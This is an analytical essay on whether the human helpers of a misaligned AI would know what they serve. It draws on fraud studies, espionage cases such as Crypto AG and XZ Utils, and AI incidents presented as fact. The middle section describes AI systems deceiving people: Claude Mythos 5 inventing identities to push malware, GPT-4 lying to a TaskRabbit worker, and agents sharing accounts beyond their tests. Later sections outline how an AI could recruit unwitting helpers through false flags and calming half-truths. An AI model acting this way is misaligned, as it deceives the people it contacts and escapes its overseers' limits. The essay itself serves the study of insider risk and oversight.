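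General warnings may not make people much better at telling good systems from bad ones. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested a general warning about misleading articles on social media. It reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A similar warning about AI might make the office manager slightly more suspicious of every agent, but no better at identifying the one working against her.

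People who learn of an incident also rely on the explanation they are given. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming its incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a security failure and two alignment problems, which were the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

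OpenAI's first account was also incomplete, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). The company's agents began to break loose in May, but it disclosed this only at the end of July, and METR's investigation in August showed that the situation was much worse than the announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued that nobody should build such systems, so they are not neutral observers. Still, a manager who read only the first explanations could reasonably have gone on trusting her agent.

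### What people do when the facts refute a belief

Now suppose the developer gives a specific warning, announcing that this particular model has been pursuing a hidden goal and publishing the evidence. People who think knowing allies matter could accept everything so far and still argue that many helpers would carry on anyway.

The most famous study of this kind of loyalty is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The believers expected flying saucers to rescue them, and some had given up jobs or possessions. No saucer or flood came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and believers who had avoided publicity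 began calling newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In his account, the believers could not undo their sacrifices, so they looked for other people to agree with them.

If that were how people usually behaved, exposing a misaligned AI might lead its most devoted dupes to recruit others. But the story seems to be largely untrue. Thomas Kelly went through newly unsealed papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and found that the group had sought converts well before the date of the flood. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered, for example by fabricating psychic messages, and argues that they knew their central claims were false.

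People sometimes keep a refuted belief, and Kelly's findings don't show otherwise. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden's *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962) describes an evangelical group whose members spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out still believing and decided that God had been testing them, but they made little effort to convert anyone.

Laboratory studies suggest that most people accept a correction, at least in part. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people. They found almost no sign that people believed a false claim more strongly after seeing the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

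But people can keep an impression after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them invented scores, and then told them the scores meant nothing. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low ones did. A helper who had thought of an AI as honest for a year might likewise keep some of that impression, even after accepting that the evidence for it was worthless.

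### Fraud victims who reject the warning

Unlike many fraud victims, the people in those experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. Fraud victims are therefore a better guide to helpers who have given an AI their money, reputation or affection.

Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan interviewed 20 victims of romance fraud for *The Online Dating Romance Scam* (2016). Some could not accept that the relationship was a fraud, or could not separate the person they had loved from the criminal who had invented him. This left them open to being cheated again. Someone who loves a chatbot persona might find the truth even harder to accept, because there is no human impostor behind the persona. They would have to believe that the same AI that wrote every affectionate message was using them.

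Most people respond when somebody warns them personally. In 2014 Australia's consumer regulator began sending letters to people whose overseas transfers looked like payments to fraudsters. More than half of those who got a letter stopped sending money, at least for a time, though a substantial minority carried on. The regulator could see only the transfers, so it could not tell whether some who stopped had found another way to pay, or whether some who carried on were sending money to real relatives.

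The contractor would probably be among the first to leave, because he has no affection for his client and can find other customers. Executives who had publicly approved the AI would find it harder to stop helping. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose a company division to fund and then learned that it was doing badly. When asked to fund it again, they gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice did. A chief executive who had told her board that an AI was safe would have similar reasons to interpret the evidence in its favor, and her continued help would matter far more than the contractor's.

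### Who is left after exposure

People who keep helping a misaligned AI after it has been exposed may still not know that it is misaligned. Some will never see the evidence, and others will see it and sincerely think it is wrong. They remain unknowing helpers, except for those who suspect the evidence is right and refuse to look. People who accept the evidence and keep helping become knowing helpers, even if they don't like the AI. A hospital might keep using the AI for weeks because it needs that long to replace the system that runs its pharmacy. A contractor might keep helping because he has already signed a false document and the AI reminds him that the police would question him too.

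The share of helpers who know what the AI is could grow as evidence spreads. Suppose an AI has 1,000 helpers, of whom 20 know what it is. Credible evidence then reaches 880 of the other 980. Of those 880, 80% believe it and leave, 15% reject it and carry on, and 5% believe it and stay. Later, stronger evidence leads 90% of those who missed or rejected the first evidence to leave, while everyone who already knew stays.

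| | Before exposure | After the first evidence | After stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who don't know | 980 | 232 | 23 |
| Helpers who know | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Share who know | 2% | 22% | 74% |

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% believe the evidence and stay. If only 1% stayed and the other 4% left, 29 people would know, and they would make up a little over half of those remaining. The example also treats everyone alike, although an AI would presumably work hardest to keep the helpers it needed most.

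Even so, each side of the debate could be right about a different period. Before the AI is exposed, nearly all its helpers are unknowing. Afterwards it has far fewer helpers, and a growing share of them know what they are helping. Which period matters more depends on whether the AI still needs people after it is exposed.

In the example, 44 of the 64 people who know at the end began as unknowing helpers. They had no disloyal plan before the evidence came out, so a loyalty check before then would probably have found nothing.

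## People whom AI systems have already used or tried to use

AI systems have already tried to get things from people by deceiving them, and some of those people complied. In the most serious case, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a program, into accepting malicious code.

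The table shows which of the four facts about an AI's request each person knew at the time.

| Who | That an AI was behind it | What it was for | That the AI's goals were misaligned | That it could hurt people | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer, 2026 | Unclear | Only that the code was malicious | No | Yes | Refused |
| AISI's testers, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but not how the AI would go about it | No | No | Stopped the tests after an alert |
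| Philadelphia police, 2026 | No | No | No | No | The tip ended up marked as spam |
| TaskRabbit worker, 2023 | Asked, and the AI lied | No | Nothing to know | No | Helped |
| People in a scam study, 2026 | No | No | Nothing to know | No | Almost half did as the AI asked |
| RentAHuman workers, 2026 | Yes | Sometimes | No way to tell | Depends on the job | Some did the jobs |
| Applicants to an AI-run shop, 2026 | Some didn't | Yes | Nothing to know, as far as anyone has found | No | Some got jobs |

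"Nothing to know" means that the AI was doing what the people running it wanted.

### The maintainer who refused

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model to break into a small practice network and bring back a hidden piece of data. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted approaches and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to put malicious code into a GitHub project that it thought the machine downloaded software from. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

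Anyone can propose a change to a public project, but a maintainer has to accept it, so the model needed a person's help. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the model researched the maintainers, invented several people and pressed for approval in their names. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the sequence in more detail, based on Anthropic's account. The model proposed its change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer used an isolated system to run other code that the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model then invented another person and used that identity to vouch for the change by email and endorse it in public.

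The maintainer refused to accept the code, perhaps partly because of that warning. The model was still pressing when it reached its limit on how much text it could process. tbreak reports that GitHub disabled the fake accounts, and AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted.

The maintainer could refuse without knowing who was asking, because malicious code is a good reason to say no whether it comes from a criminal or an AI. It helped that the maintainer could inspect the code. The contractor who rents servers to a fictitious trading firm has less to inspect, because there is nothing wrong with the servers themselves.

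Mythos 5 used a pretext although nobody had told it to deceive people, which supports part of the argument for unknowing helpers. The pretext didn't work, which counts against another part. But AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt, and only narrowly. An AI can also try many people. If 95% of maintainers would refuse, an AI that approached 50 of them would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one who accepted (1 − 0.95^50), unless the early targets warned the others. People have run similar plots, such as the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

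Other AI agents were easier to recruit. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. If AIs can help each other like this, a misaligned one may need fewer human helpers, knowing or unknowing.

### The testers who gave it internet access

AISI's staff gave Mythos 5 far more help than the maintainer did. They connected it to the internet so it could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure everything it could do. Without the internet connection, it could not have contacted the maintainers.

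The testers knew they were dealing with an AI and had chosen its task, but didn't expect it to target strangers. AISI says it had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. No one had told the model to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

They also made the task harder by mistake, because the instructions in some runs wrongly ruled out the intended solution. This mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since the agent also went out of bounds in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

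AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and ended every run within an hour. The team caught it through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

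These people count as helpers of a misaligned AI because they gave it what it needed to try methods they would have rejected, even though they wanted it to solve the challenge. Executives who approve an AI's role in research are in a similar position. Both groups have authority and good intentions, and both rely on how earlier systems behaved.

### A model that misjudged its target

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainers as "personas" who were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it had very poor grounds for this. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of the kind that AI coding assistants read, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid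 justification in the answers of the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task.

They then replayed the episode in a simulation, stopping just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet after only about four edits, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

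So a correct answer could have wrongly reassured a manager who asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable. The model's reasoning could also mislead a reader. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed a similar incident in Anthropic's own tests, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the AISI case immediately.

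Anthropic's replays suggest that doubts have much more effect early on. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

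In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the highest rate among the models AISI tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and none of the other six models did so in more than 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

### The false tip to the police

An AI can also use people without needing anything from them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

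A detective who followed up the tip would have wasted time on it without knowing any of the four facts. But the model had no apparent use for a detective and was only completing a practice task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as minimal in impact and much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had disclosed earlier.

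The case is more useful as evidence of how long it can take people to learn that an AI has misled them. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". By contrast, AISI contained its incident and published a report on it within about a week of discovering it.

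### The worker who asked whether it was a robot

In the best-known earlier case, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and avoid being shut down before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

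The worker asked GPT-4, half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. GPT-4 had been told to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

This worker suspected the first of the four facts and asked about it directly, which is more than most people would do. The lie worked partly because it made the suspicious request a reason to help, since someone with poor eyesight might well need help with a visual puzzle. The job was also too small to be worth investigating.

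The test is weaker evidence of GPT-4's independence than people often assume. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that the researchers gave it a good deal of help, including the suggestion to use TaskRabbit. The worker did not know they were taking part in a safety test, and GPT-4 was pursuing a goal that its testers had given it.

### A week of conversation

GPT-4 needed the worker's trust for only a few minutes. A misaligned AI might need to keep someone's trust for much longer. Research on romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending a target by text message before asking for money, offers some evidence on whether it could. In Gilad Gressel and colleagues' *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with both a human operator and an AI agent without knowing which was which.

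The participants trusted the AI more than the human, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). When their partners asked them to do something, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Those percentages represent ten and four people out of 22, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The researchers were directing the AI, and the participants had volunteered for a study, which may have made them more willing to agree to a request. Even so, the result weakens the idea that an AI would need human go-betweens to gain people's trust. It also suggests that people might not realize they were dealing with an AI, even after a long acquaintance.

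### People who work for an AI

Workers on RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people, may not know what a job is for. The journalist Reece Rogers described signing up in *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups* (*Wired*, 2026). One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, supposedly to thank the company for creating Claude. The delivery turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up.

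In that case, knowing that the client was an AI was misleading, because it made an ordinary advertisement look like an AI's own idea. A misaligned AI could exploit the opposite mistake, since workers who are used to finding a company's marketing department behind strange requests may assume there is one behind the next request too.

An AI has also hired people for ongoing work rather than a single errand. In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided who to hire. According to Andon Labs, some applicants didn't realise they were talking to an AI, and Luna didn't always volunteer this. The people it hired had contracts with Andon Labs and knew that an AI was managing them.

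Luna's staff knew what their work was for because they could see that it was a shop. They would have found it much harder to tell whether Luna had some further use for the money or the premises. Nothing suggests that it did, but any evidence would more likely be in the owner's accounts than in the till and shelves that a shop assistant sees.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

No one has shown that the AI had a lasting hidden goal in any of these cases. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a test, GPT-4 was carrying out its testers' instructions, and Luna was running a shop. So strictly speaking, the people in the table aren't the kind of unknowing helpers the debate is mainly about. Their cases show how AI systems treat people who are useful for a task. A system that wanted power might choose its targets more carefully and be more patient with them.

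The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions of such models have. AISI says it can't tell how likely the same behaviour would be elsewhere. In October, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Environments like that should make such incidents rarer in future tests.

These cases don't show that knowing allies are rare. None of the AIs asked anyone to side with it against its developer, so nobody had the chance to accept. They approached people who held a useful position or were available for hire, and most such people are unsuspecting. Even if one person in 50 would knowingly help a misaligned AI, the chance of finding at least one ally among ten people chosen without regard to their sympathies would be only about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). At one person in a thousand, it would be about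 1%. Both sides of the debate should therefore have expected no allies among so few people.

The public record probably misses successful cases of both knowing and unknowing help. An employee who had knowingly deleted logs for an AI would have good reason to hide it, and someone whom an AI had completely fooled wouldn't know there was anything to report.

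## How spies and fraudsters have used people who did not know

Spies and criminals relied on unknowing helpers long before AI systems did, and investigators have reconstructed some of their operations in detail. In these cases, the share of helpers who are unknowing depends mostly on the job. People who sell, carry, install or approve things often don't know whom they are serving, while people who hand over guarded secrets nearly always know that they are betraying someone.

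### The cipher company that the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which trusted them to protect the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a 2020 Washington Post investigation, bases its account on the two agencies' internal histories.

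The founder, Boris Hagelin, knew whom he was helping. In 1951, over dinner with an old friend who was an American codebreaker, he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. He felt loyal to the United States, which also paid him. When he grew old, the agencies bought him out for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners' names.

Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's involvement. Successive chief executives and a few others also knew, but the company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s. Even if ten of them knew at any one time, at least 96% did not. The customers also helped unknowingly, by paying for the machines that exposed them.

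Crypto's staff were more convincing when they didn't know that its machines were rigged. Hans Buehler sold the machines in Iran for years without knowing, so he couldn't reveal the secret when Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months.

But good engineers kept repairing the flaws. In 1977 the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently fixed the Syrian machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break, and the factory had built 50 machines with it before executives noticed.

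The agencies solved this problem with a knowing ally. In 1979 they invited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who was fond of the United States, to what he thought was a job interview. There they told him who owned the company and recruited him. He delivered rigged designs to the engineers, and his reputation discouraged them from arguing. The CIA's history calls him the "irreplaceable man". He mattered more than any single unknowing employee, but his role depended on those employees.

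Some of the engineers were partly aware. Caflisch and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, found that they could break one machine by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. The chief executive told a few researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government imposed limits, and they asked fewer questions. Spoerndli later said he had told himself that it might be good for the Americans to know what dictators were doing. A misaligned AI could quiet a suspicious engineer with a similar half-truth, such as saying that some odd code was there for a confidential client.

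The operation continued long after it was publicized. After his release, Buehler told Swiss journalists about his suspicions, and in 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* described the company's links to the NSA. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying the machines again almost immediately. The BND left in 1993, while the CIA carried on until 2018. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) points out that outsiders had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new.

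### Working for someone else than you think

False-flag recruitment means misleading recruits about whom they will be working for. The recruiter may also hide what the job is, as in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. On 13 February 2017 two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. They said that men posing as television producers had hired them for a prank show. They had already been paid to play similar tricks on strangers, so the attack would have seemed like another prank.

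Nobody has settled whether Aisyah and Huong were telling the truth. Prosecutors argued that they knew the substance was dangerous, partly because Huong hurried to wash her hands. The judge found enough evidence to continue the trial, but in 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Their behaviour afterwards fits their account fairly well. Four North Korean suspects left the country the same day, while Huong went back to the airport two days later and police arrested her there.

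People recruited under a false flag can also know what job they are doing. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes how the FBI tested Robert Hoffman, who had recently retired from the US Navy. It sent him a letter from a supposed Russian named Vladimir, who offered to pay for his technical expertise. Hoffman agreed within hours and left three batches of submarine secrets at the foot of a tree. He knew he was betraying his country, but he didn't know that the FBI was collecting the secrets.

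Fraudsters use the same method on loyal employees. In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call and saw the officer and several colleagues, all AI-generated fakes. He then sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers.

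### The volunteer who maintained XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, took more than two years. Lasse Collin maintained the tool almost alone. From late 2021 a contributor calling himself Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else take over. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Tan was the obvious person to help, and Collin gradually gave him authority to publish new versions.

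In February 2024 Tan published a version with a hidden back door that could have let the attackers run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the back door in late March, before it had reached most systems.

Collin had done nothing disloyal, yet he helped the attackers about as much as a bribed accomplice could have. They used false identities to press him and vouch for the plan, much as Claude Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's test, but they had also earned his trust with two years of real work. Freund suspected no one and found the back door by investigating a slow login.

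### People whom Russian services recruit online

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working there under diplomatic cover. Russia replaced them with people it often recruits on messaging apps such as Telegram. Russian officers carried out 64% of Russia-linked incidents in Europe before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). The campaign is still growing. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 in the year to September 2026, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies count reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

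*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, studies 172 people involved in 151 incidents since February 2022. It finds that about 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence and that money was the most important motive. The researchers could establish clear pro-Kremlin views in 26 cases (15%), and all but one of those people knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

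That means at least 15% knew, but nobody has published a figure for how many of the other 146 did. Officials tend to think many of them didn't know. A German security source told OCCRP, in *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, that such agents often can't tell whether their client is a secret service or a criminal gang. RFE/RL (2025) reported that recruits are usually unwitting, though it also described a video, signed in the name of Russian military intelligence, that openly asked compatriots abroad to get in touch. People under arrest also have good reason to say they didn't know.

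The recruits differ in how much they know. According to the IISS, some don't know what is in the packages they carry. But The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* describes a man who accepted an offer of $4,000 on Telegram to burn down a building in Wrocław, and he must have known that was illegal, whoever he thought was paying. Court records quoted in *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus* show that one assignment passed through at least five intermediaries before it reached a 21-year-old in debt, who knew nothing of the wider context. Such people are paid accomplices in a crime, but they may not know they are helping Russia.

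Russian handlers also exploit other people's ideologies. ICCT describes Telegram channels that were made to look like those of British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. In another case, after an attempt to burn a house failed, handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. A misaligned AI could recruit successionists in the same way, or people who hate AI and would think they were sabotaging it.

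Each believer probably matters more than each of the other recruits. ICCT found that believers earned more, arguably because they would attempt more sophisticated attacks, and some had approached the Russian services themselves. If each of the 25 who knew did five times as much damage as anyone else, they would account for about 46% of the total damage (125 / 272).

RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports that the others are paid a few hundred to a few thousand euros, and sometimes nothing. The 18-year-old convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius had been promised €10,000 but received a used car.

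Recruits are not always disposable, though. In *Russia’s low-level agents*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Soviet services gave successful beginners harder assignments and secret training. A recruit who starts by photographing a warehouse for a stranger may therefore understand much more about what he is doing by the time he is asked to burn it.

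### What surveys of insider incidents count

Surveys of companies also find that most insider incidents involve no disloyalty. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 study of the cost of insider incidents attributed 55% of 7,868 incidents to negligence or mistakes, 25% to malicious insiders and 20% to employees whom an outsider had outsmarted, usually to steal their passwords. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risks, paid for the study. Verizon, which sells security services, found in its own 2024 report that 68% of data breaches involved someone making a mistake or falling for a trick, a figure that excludes deliberate misuse.

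These numbers support the claim about unknowing helpers less than they seem to, because they include negligent employees. Someone who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong person isn't helping anyone in particular. Without the negligent cases, Ponemon's figures leave 20 deceived employees for every 25 malicious ones, so only 44% were unknowing. But many of the malicious insiders were presumably stealing for themselves rather than helping a hidden client, so the unknowing share of actual helpers may be higher.

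The surveys may also miss the most serious cases. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service. They give no figures for this. Such insiders may be mistaken about which group they are working for.

### Spies who knew what they were doing

US espionage cases are the best evidence against the claim that most helpers would be unknowing. Herbig's study, for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60% volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. An older count in *Treason 101* is similar, with 87 volunteers, 24 people recruited by family or friends, and 29 recruited by a foreign service.

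Their motives were much like those people expect an AI's knowing allies to have. Money was a motive for 28% of Herbig's post-1990 group, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22%. More than two-thirds received no payment. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba without pay because they admired its revolution. Analysts don't always sort motives the same way. In an earlier analysis reported by The Washington Times (2008), ideology or allegiance was the main motive for 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, and money was the main motive for 10.

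The contrast with Crypto AG exists partly because a salesman can sell a rigged machine in good faith, while an analyst who leaves secret documents under a tree for a foreigner must know that this isn't part of her job.

| Help needed | Can it look innocent? | What the helper usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Building or selling a rigged product | Yes | Very little, apart from a few managers |
| Giving a newcomer authority | Yes | Nothing about the plan |
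| Carrying a parcel | Yes | Sometimes not even what is inside |
| Setting fire to a building | No | That it is a crime, but often not for whom |
| Handing over state secrets | Rarely | That it is a betrayal, and usually for whom |

Prosecution explains much of the rest, because a database of offenders leaves out most people who had no guilty intent. Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets information from 100 people, and only 10 of them know who they are helping. If prosecutors convict five of those 10 and nobody else, the database will include only people who knew, although 90% of the service's sources did not.

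Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States, did something like this. He advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. He paid some Americans to write reports, which he said were for clients in Asia. Yeo went to prison, but people who believed him and included no secrets in their reports had committed no obvious crime and wouldn't appear in Herbig's figures.

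### How far an AI could copy them

A misaligned AI could carry out some of these schemes on a far larger scale. Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one tired volunteer. An AI could befriend the maintainers of hundreds of projects at once and would need only one of them to give in. But one failure could expose many of its other attempts, because people pass on warnings. Within weeks of Freund's discovery, two open-source foundations warned maintainers about similar approaches elsewhere.

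An AI could also do Widman's job. The CIA needed a human expert to supply the rigged designs and reassure the engineers, but a company that already relied on an AI for its designs might accept the AI's explanations too. That would remove one of the main reasons Crypto AG needed an insider who knew about the rigging.

A state's money and protection would be harder for an AI to replace. The CIA and BND could afford to buy a company, and the BND secretly provided the $1 million that freed Buehler. The people who blew up a Polish railway line in November 2025 escaped to Belarus, and the North Korean suspects in Kim Jong-nam's killing flew home. An AI might earn or steal enough to hire couriers, but it has no country where an accomplice could hide. People who knowingly helped an AI would therefore run a greater risk than those who knowingly helped a government, so an AI would have more reason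 to use people who didn't know.

North Korea's remote IT workers show how few knowing accomplices a scheme run from abroad may need. Christina Chapman, an American sentenced to prison in 2025, kept company laptops in her Arizona home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. She helped them use stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 companies, whose managers thought they were hiring Americans. An AI would also lack a local address, and one knowing accomplice might be enough for it to work through hundreds of unknowing employers.

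States also win allies through their history. One of the believers in ICCT's study had fought for a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier, and Widman had spent a happy year in America as a student. People walk into embassies because they know the country exists and might want their help. Nobody can volunteer to help an AI's secret plan without first learning about it, so a hidden AI would have no volunteers, who made up 60% of the recent spies Herbig studied. Its closest substitute would be the attachment some users already feel towards chatbots.

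A misaligned AI could also use a false flag, relying on the history of the state it pretends to represent. It could write as a Russian officer to someone who already wanted to spy for Russia, as the FBI did with Hoffman. The AI would have to imitate a real intelligence service well enough to avoid suspicion, but Hoffman needed little persuading.

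## What vetting for loyalty catches and what it misses

Vetters try to stop people like Robert Hoffman, who agreed within hours to give submarine secrets to someone he thought was Russian. They would have found nothing wrong with Lasse Collin, the volunteer who gave an attacker control of XZ Utils because the attacker had done useful work for two years. An organisation that relies on vetting to protect it from a misaligned AI therefore guards mainly against helpers who would know they were doing wrong.

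### What vetters look for

A basic check confirms that applicants are who they say they are and that their work history is real. For more sensitive jobs, vetters may also look into criminal records, debts, suspicious travel, associates and psychological weaknesses, according to Martin and Mercer. In many of these checks, vetters are looking for a possible motive. Someone in debt might take a bribe, a foreign government might pressure them through relatives abroad, and a grievance might make them want revenge.

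The US government decides who gets a security clearance using 13 guidelines, known as SEAD-4, which cover areas including allegiance, foreign influence and money. They deal with manipulation mainly where a foreign tie or a money problem could expose someone to pressure. None of them measures how easily a stranger with a plausible story could deceive a person who has neither.

Vetters already ask about political allegiance, so they could also ask about successionism. They would mostly find people who talk about it openly and want a worthy successor, but someone who would support any successor could lie.

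*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a paper by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides protection against insiders into three parts. Pre-trust measures, such as screening job applicants, apply before a person gets access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring, repeat checks and limits on each person's access, apply afterwards. Foundations, such as good management and clear responsibility for risk, support both.

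Screening applicants isn't enough, because most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. An engineer might join an AI company with no opinion about AI rights, then want to rescue a model after working with it every day for two years. Repeat checks might reveal the change, but Martin and Mercer say that much of personnel security is supported by little evidence and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs. Even narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

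### Vetting at AI companies

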